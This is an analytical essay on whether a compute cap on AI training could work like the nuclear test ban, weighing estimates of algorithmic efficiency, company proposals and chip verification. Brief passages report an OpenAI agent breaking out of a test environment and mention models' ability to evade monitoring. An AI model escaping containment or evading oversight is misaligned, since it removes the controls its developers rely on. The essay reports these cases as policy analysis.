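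A Congress government had already prepared for a test in 1995, so the idea did not originate with the BJP. Prime Minister H. D. Deve Gowda's coalition government also considered a test in 1997, but he declined because of the country's economic problems. The BJP had fewer reservations. It also led a fragile coalition that had survived a confidence vote by only 13 votes, and the tests were initially very popular.

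The scientists' wish to test somewhat supports the idea that a country needs a substitute for testing before it accepts a ban. In 1996 India had one old test and little basis for reliable simulation, and it refused to sign. In 1998 it gathered more data from new tests and offered to accept parts of the treaty. The comparison is weak because the government had changed and the offer also had a diplomatic purpose. According to Mistry, India hoped to exchange its signature for relief from sanctions and access to foreign technology.

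The US stewardship programme probably gave India a good argument against the treaty, but not its main reason for refusing to sign. India's lack of a comparable programme may have mattered more, because a ban in 1996 would have left its scientists with a single test to learn from. India still has not signed, which suggests that the 1998 tests did not overcome its other objections. Santhanam would say that those tests also failed to provide a substitute for further testing.

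## How much AI progress a compute cap would leave: the measurements

India refused the test ban in 1996, when its scientists had only a single old explosion to base simulations on. Leaders in AI would likewise want to know how much they could still achieve under a compute cap. That depends on how fast training methods improve and whether they would keep improving once compute stopped growing. Researchers have measured past improvement in several ways, and their estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more. The evidence about improvement under a cap is only indirect.

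### Effective compute

Effective compute combines a developer's hardware and methods in one number. It is the amount of compute the developer would need to get the same result with the methods of an earlier date:

E = C × g^t

Here C is the physical compute, at most the amount the cap allows, g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since the cap began. If g is 3, a training run at the cap after three years achieves as much as one 27 times larger would have achieved at the start. If g is 10, it achieves as much as one 1,000 times larger.

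To keep capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improved. If g is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. The last column of the table shows how long developers would need, under a fixed cap, to match what a run 100 times the cap could do at the start.

| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute after three years | Cap needed after three years to hold capability still | Time for a fixed cap to lose a factor of 100 |
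|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 10^21 FLOP | 2 years |
| 60 | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.1 years |

A falling cap is also harder to enforce, because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example with g at 3, in which a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

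The formula assumes that g is the same for small and large training runs, and that the cap does not change g. There is evidence against both assumptions.

### Estimates from 2 a year to 60

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In later stages, especially reinforcement learning, they reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want. Most estimates of g cover only pretraining.

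*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models, estimated how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and credited the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth they cannot explain by other means. Ho and colleagues concluded that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

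Most writers on compute limits once relied on that estimate, but it is now mainly of historical interest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for others added less than another factor of 10. They could explain most of the rest only if some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold for the period, or 2.1-fold a year.

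Patel and Han (2026) also found a figure near 2. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. But the largest training run used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 cap in the example.

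Magic, a small developer of coding models, reports a much higher rate for its own work. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's methods became about 505 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, a gain of roughly 30-fold a year. Magic says it can now match the pretraining of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Some of the 505-fold gain was catching up, because Magic's 2024 methods were less efficient than those of every rival on its chart.

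Magic's results also show that extra compute does not improve a model in proportion. Using 14 times as much compute lowered the error in predicting private computer code from 0.222 to 0.202. The next tenfold increase lowered it only to 0.194.

Much of the disagreement about g comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large modern models with two baselines. Relative to the LSTM, an older design, the models' efficiency grew by about 63 per cent a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most current language models, their efficiency stayed twice as high, with no yearly gain. A high past value of g therefore does not guarantee that today's best methods will improve.

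Estimates also differ in whether they count gains made after pretraining. Those based on test scores can include these gains, but those based on pretraining leave them out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though it also made the models more expensive to run. OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

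### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. For each piece of text, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct continuation. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a lower loss means better predictions.

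METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, the probability a model assigns to the correct continuation typically rises by about 2 per cent a year; at the faster rate, it rises by about 17 per cent.

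Better algorithms probably account for part of this acceleration, but the published data cannot show how much. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates and, as Raschka regretted, does not give training compute. The newer models may simply have used much more compute.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. If gw is right, the rate since February overstates how fast OpenAI's algorithms normally improve.

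The acceleration also doesn't appear in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response from the rival company Anthropic, makes this point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference.

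In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress of this kind to expect by comparing 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

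A cap on training compute could also count reinforcement learning, which would leave developers less room. But it would not limit the compute they use to run a finished model for longer on each problem.

### What researchers could still discover

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. An earlier paper, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), investigated how many past discoveries would have been possible under a cap. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two models with published methods, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total operations used in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second.

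| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for the model to read | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of most language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

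A cap on total operations and a cap on hardware would block different work. Researchers developed ZeRO without a large training run, so a cap on operations would not have stopped them. But they needed the equivalent of about 50 H100 chips, so a low enough cap on hardware could have. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible operations to develop, many because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed only brief tests.

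Even caps as strict as eight H100 chips, or the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result was unwelcome to Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed in AI development for safety.

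The half that remains might contain much less than half of the progress, because a minor improvement counts as much as the Transformer. The totals also leave out unpublished failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that an idea succeeds in large models. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so they might have made some of the blocked discoveries with less of it.

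Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used to develop each one rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the typical hardware used would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each training run would be looser than the same cap on a researcher's total, because Barnett's figures add up all the models trained for a paper.

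### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same level of prediction. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level and 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that even an early version of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

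The other gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which contributed another factor of 3.7 by 2023. These two changes made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress the researchers could account for. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the researchers estimated total progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

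Under a cap at the 2023 level, developers who had not yet adopted the Transformer could still have gained 352-fold by switching, but its advantage would have stopped growing. The training compute of notable models was rising about fourfold a year over this period, so some of what looked like steady algorithmic progress was the effect of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

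*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with two simple models, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

Ordinary model: capability = A × T

Scale-limited model: capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000 in either model. Researchers then raise A to 1,000 while a cap holds T at 100. Capability rises to 100,000 in the ordinary model but stays at 10,000 in the scale-limited one, because developers don't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. The scale-limited model is a deliberately extreme case, and real progress probably lies between the two.

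A cap might also make improvements harder to find. If a method helps only large models, researchers who run small experiments may discard it. Magic found that many changes improved tiny models but did not help big ones. It now tests each change on three models, the largest using about 100 times the compute of the smallest, and keeps the change if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. Every few weeks, Magic also trains a model at a tenth of full scale.

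The history of the Transformer is somewhat reassuring on this point. The Transformer produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, but its inventors' published experiments used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Barnett's example of a cap, 10^21 FLOP a month, would have allowed 25 times that much computation in a single month. Researchers could see that the design was promising long before anyone could measure its full value.

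The evidence for scale-dependent gains also has weaknesses. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and leading models have many thousands of times more. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything since 2023, including most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their historical data and found it negligible, but compute and methods were improving together in those years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Direct experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but its size in leading models is uncertain because the models tested were so small.

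Developers may also have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises this possibility, and Patel and Han give it some support. They think model research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, for instance by preventing failures in long training runs. Under a cap, researchers could spend that effort on getting more from the compute they had. Many data improvements would also remain available, since Patel and Han found that these produced large gains in small models.

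A cap would therefore probably reduce g, but not to 1, the value at which efficiency stops improving. The size of the reduction would probably depend on how strict the cap was and whether it covered experiments as well as final training runs.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese laboratories give some idea of how developers respond when compute is scarce. Barnett argued that the controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress there because the laboratories already had enough hardware for the kind of research in the catalogue. Barnett based this prediction on the compute that past discoveries had required and did not measure the controls' effect.

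Chinese developers have continued to find better methods. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though companies tend to cite their own work. Magic estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Muse Spark, from the American company Meta, is about 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

Magic's measurements also allow a rough comparison of Chinese methods with those of the chipmaker Nvidia. The last three columns show how many times more compute each model used than Magic says it would need for equally good predictions. Lower numbers mean more efficient methods.

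| Model | Training compute | Private code | Research papers | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 (China) | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Two of the three Chinese models were clearly more efficient than Nvidia's on code, but all three were much less efficient on maths. Compute scarcity has not obviously made Chinese pretraining more efficient, but it hasn't left Chinese pretraining far behind either. Magic wanted to show that its own methods were better than all of these, but that gave it no particular reason to favour either country.

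The controls are a poor imitation of a cap because they restrict which chips a company can buy, not how much compute it can use in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro took more compute to train than Nvidia's model, and all three Chinese models used more than 10^24 FLOP. Barnett (2026) also points to smuggling, which would make the real shortage smaller than the rules alone would cause.

Chinese laboratories can also borrow from competitors that face no such limits, and most of the innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from other organisations. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would run very large experiments for others to learn from. The Chinese experience therefore shows that a developer with fewer chips can stay close behind the leaders, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the leaders would advance if everyone had fewer chips.

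### AI that does AI research

AI systems that could do much of the research might raise g even under a cap. Scher and Thiergart expected algorithmic research to be among the earlier kinds of intellectual work that AI could automate. According to Lorica, by late 2026 Pachocki thought AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

A cap on training runs would do little to prevent this, because developers could still run the models they already had. Barnett notes in a 2026 paper that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Models able to automate research could then drive rapid algorithmic progress without another large training run.

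Automated researchers would still need compute for experiments. They might propose thousands of changes a day, but under Magic's procedure each change would require three training runs. A limit on the size of individual runs would leave room for many small experiments, while a limit on total hardware would force developers to choose among them. Work on data might speed up the most. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing alone. But if most of the remaining gains appear only at large scale, faster research would produce methods that nobody under the cap could fully use.

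The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz said later that month that compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

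A government would need such evidence to decide how quickly to lower a cap. If automation raised g from 3 to 10, developers' effective compute under a fixed cap would grow a hundredfold in two years instead of about four.

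## Would AI leaders accept a compute cap for the same reason?

More efficient algorithms make a compute cap harder to enforce, but they might make leading developers more willing to accept one. The United States gave up explosive nuclear tests but kept its simulations, experiments and inspections. A leading AI developer might similarly give up ever-larger training runs and still have researchers who could keep finding better methods under the cap.

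This is an inference from the nuclear case, and it has four steps:

1. Leaders resist limits that would end their advance.
2. A compute cap leaves algorithms free, so their advance would continue.
3. Leaders employ the best researchers, so they would do well in a contest over algorithms.
4. A cap therefore costs leaders less than it seems to, and they may agree to one.

### What company leaders proposed in late 2026

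The first step fits what the leaders have said. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a general slowing of the most advanced AI, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement.

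Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took a similar position on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing they had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

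Both companies cite the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for limits, and a leader who fears that might accept a limit without any substitute. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did this "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run until January 2027, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He guesses that the run will be the company's largest so far. These decisions resemble the American testing moratorium of 1992, which also came before the substitute and was easy to reverse. They provide little evidence about whether either company would accept a permanent cap.

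OpenAI's choice of measure is evidence against the argument. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale. A compute cap would let a developer keep improving its models through better pretraining algorithms, but a perplexity limit would restrict those gains as well as gains from more compute. A company that wanted to keep advancing through better algorithms would have been wiser to propose a compute cap. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

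But a perplexity limit has a gap of its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures but that loss had three drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese site Phoenix Tech summarises them in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026):

- Loss misses what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though it was the weaker model.
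- Companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

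Lorica takes another problem from Anthropic's reply, which is that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Supporters of a perplexity limit can answer that OpenAI never meant it to stand alone. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

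Scientists at both companies are publicly looking for limits that would take better methods into account, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But these proposals are easy to make because they don't bind either company.

### How proposals treat algorithms

The second step, that a cap leaves algorithms free, depends on how governments write the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal that is meant to block algorithmic progress too. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold back superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the higher limit to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their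 equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because models could otherwise keep improving below the limit. This would be like a test ban that also closed the weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but they hope governments will accept the agreement anyway because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Their proposal relies on fear of the technology and offers leaders no substitute for the research they would give up.

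AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different approach in a scenario called Plan A, published in July 2026. In it, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls Plan A an arms control deal between the United States and China. Roughly, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two countries would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

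Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold, though for regulation and not as a cap. When it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

| Proposal | Main limit | Treatment of better algorithms |
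|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement of November 2025 | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Bans much of the research |
| Plan A | No superintelligence until 2040 | Makes research public, with bans by agreement |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity, at levels not yet named | Counts gains in pretraining but not in reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic's threshold | Rules for large developers above 10^25 FLOP, no ban | Leaves research free |

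Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve, without restricting research. But Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research too.

### Which leaders would gain

A company with unusually good methods would lose less under a cap than one that relies on having more chips. Anthropic may be such a company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of its models that year, though Nesov points out that its top models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

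This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument. But McCandlish also said that the 10^25 threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and the company supports it anyway. That does not suggest Anthropic is trying to use its algorithms to escape regulation, although following safety rules is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a training run.

This example uses invented units to show how a cap would change the ranking of three developers. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, and the cap limits each developer to one unit of physical compute.

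| Developer | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute now | Effective compute under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the most chips | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Owner of the best methods | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Developer that is behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the cap, the developer with the best methods increases its lead in effective compute over its main rival from 1.2 times to 3 times, but its lead over the third developer shrinks from 12 times to 3 times. Whether it favors the cap depends on which of them it fears more. The developer with the most chips has the most to lose, because it falls level with a developer that used to have a tenth of its effective compute.

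A cap on the size of training runs would leave the chip owner some advantage. The owner could still run more experiments, and run finished models for more customers or for longer on each problem. A cap on total hardware would also remove much of this remaining advantage.

The developer with the best methods would also have to stop them from spreading. The United States could keep its archive of nuclear tests secret, and no other country could reproduce it without breaking the ban. But AI researchers publish papers and take what they know to new employers. If the other two developers in the table learned the same methods, all three would have an effective compute of 3 and nobody would lead.

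Both companies treat even summary figures about their training as valuable. McCandlish said that disclosing Anthropic's compute hurt the company competitively, and Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. A leader with the best researchers could plausibly stay ahead without keeping any one method secret forever, as long as it found new methods faster than others copied the old ones. But a larger company doesn't necessarily have the best researchers. Magic, a small company, reports far more efficient pretraining than several larger developers.

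Plan A would deliberately remove this advantage by publishing everything. Leaders would have to accept the deal for other reasons, such as knowing nobody else could secretly race ahead.

### A substitute that makes AI more capable

Stewardship mainly keeps old warheads working, whereas better algorithms make AI more capable, so the faster they improve, the less a cap achieves.

How serious this is depends on whether the cap is meant to stop AI progress or slow it. Suppose developers' training compute is growing fourfold a year and their algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If a cap held compute at its present level, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years instead of 1.9. This might be a good result for someone like Amodei, who wants progress to be slower but still fast. But if efficiency grew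 tenfold a year, the same cap would lengthen the wait only from about 1.2 years to 2.

Governments could slow AI progress further by lowering the cap. In the first case, where efficiency triples each year, cutting the cap to a third annually would cancel the whole gain from algorithms, but AI leaders would then have no more reason to accept it than any other halt. Governments could compromise by lowering the cap more slowly than algorithms improve. If they halved it every year, effective compute would grow by 50 per cent a year and take about 11 years to increase a hundredfold.

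All these figures assume that a cap would not slow algorithmic research. It probably would slow it somewhat, because some methods help only in very large training runs. This slowdown would make the cap more effective but less attractive to leaders.

The nuclear powers faced a milder version of this conflict. India complained that the test ban left them free to improve their weapons in laboratories, and the technical reviews suggest that they could, within limits. The American government could accept the compromise because it mainly wanted to maintain its existing weapons. AI companies compete to offer better models, so being allowed to keep their present ones would not satisfy them in the same way.

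### What inspectors could detect

The test ban's monitors can detect most nuclear explosions from far away. Satellites can also reliably find large data centres, but an AI agreement would have trouble with those that draw less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because satellites may miss them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 of them would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A developer could therefore break the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues with a cluster a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The same run would take 16 chips about five years, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to monitor any group of more than 16.

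Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible as thresholds fell. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Known smaller companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only at the start. A few firms make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them, so governments could track every new chip from the factory. This is an advantage over a nuclear test ban, under which monitors have to keep listening for explosions indefinitely. But tracking works only if governments find nearly all the existing chips before the agreement begins, and some countries may refuse to let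 inspectors into military data centres.

Algorithmic research leaves much less evidence than a training run. A cap modelled on the test ban would permit it, so inspectors would not have to look for it. But the research would still make their work harder, because each year it would reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. JASON judged that nuclear tests too small to start boosting would be of limited value to the United States, and they remain so, whereas AI training runs too small to detect become more useful every year as methods improve.

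McCandlish's disclosure made some people think this problem was already close. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so the agreement could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He reasoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Those figures are an outsider's guesses, but he is right that a low figure for some models does not show how much compute the most dangerous ones would need.

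If governments restricted research as well, they would have to check what people were working on. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Barnett concedes that this would be difficult, since a state with a classified research programme might refuse access to it, and a state without one would struggle to prove it had none. But few people can currently advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. That would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

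### Developers that are behind

India, which had conducted only one nuclear test, rejected a ban that left the nuclear powers free to run simulations based on hundreds of past tests. A country or company with few chips might be in a similar position under a compute cap. It might also welcome a cap, because a cap could narrow the gap with the leaders. The third developer in the table goes from having a twelfth of the best developer's effective compute to a third without doing anything.

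Which companies a cap constrained would depend heavily on its level. The Chinese models compared in the previous section took between 2.6 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have affected them, and Chinese companies could have kept scaling up their training runs while the largest American runs stopped. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out all of the Chinese models.

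A low cap would also favour whoever had already trained the best models. Barnett's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues would both let developers keep using existing models, just as the nuclear powers kept weapons tested before the ban. Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the cap was 10^24. A newcomer could not legally train an equally good model until training methods became 100 times as efficient, which would take about four years if efficiency tripled annually. If the agreement also stopped algorithmic research, the newcomer might never catch up.

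Leaving algorithms unrestricted could therefore help developers that are behind, whereas leaving simulation unrestricted mostly helped the countries that had already tested. India wanted the test ban to cover simulation, but a country similarly behind in AI might want a compute cap to leave algorithms unrestricted. It might also prefer Plan A, which would give it the leaders' methods.

Other parts of these proposals would probably revive India's complaints about inequality. In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and could later admit other powerful states. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can change quickly. But India has refused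 for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it gives five countries a special status.

China would have its own reasons for suspicion. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with it on AI safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Russia signed the test ban even though Washington had refused to license the computers Russia wanted for simulation, but it already had data from more than 700 tests. A country short of both chips and methods would have less reason to sign a compute cap.

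Some of the suspicion comes from within the United States. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company calling for a slower race is winning it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A Mexican ambassador made a similar criticism in 1995 of countries that banned a weapon once they could do without it. Anthropic can reply that it has asked for rules that would affect it more than most companies. Its reply would be stronger if it accepted limits that someone else set and checked, and that applied equally to companies ahead and behind.

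### Safeguards, yearly reviews and the right to leave

Clinton's conditions for joining the test ban reassured officials who feared that stewardship might fail. A leader in AI would probably want similar reassurance, and most of the nuclear arrangements have a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear arrangement | Possible counterpart under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Funding for stewardship and the laboratories | A guaranteed supply of compute for experiments below the cap |
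| Ability to resume testing | Chips that could return to large training runs |
| Better monitoring and intelligence | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence on secret projects |
| Annual assessment | A yearly report on what models under the cap can do |
| Right to withdraw and test | Right to exceed the cap after giving notice |

The ability to resume large training runs would be much more dangerous than the ability to resume nuclear tests. The United States plans on up to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test. AI companies could far more quickly switch their data centres from running existing models to a large training run. This would reassure a leader but frighten its rivals, who would know that the leader could exceed the cap at any time. Monitoring the chips would give some warning. Plan A goes further and describes a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a reference to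 the threat of nuclear retaliation. Presumably each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement collapsed.

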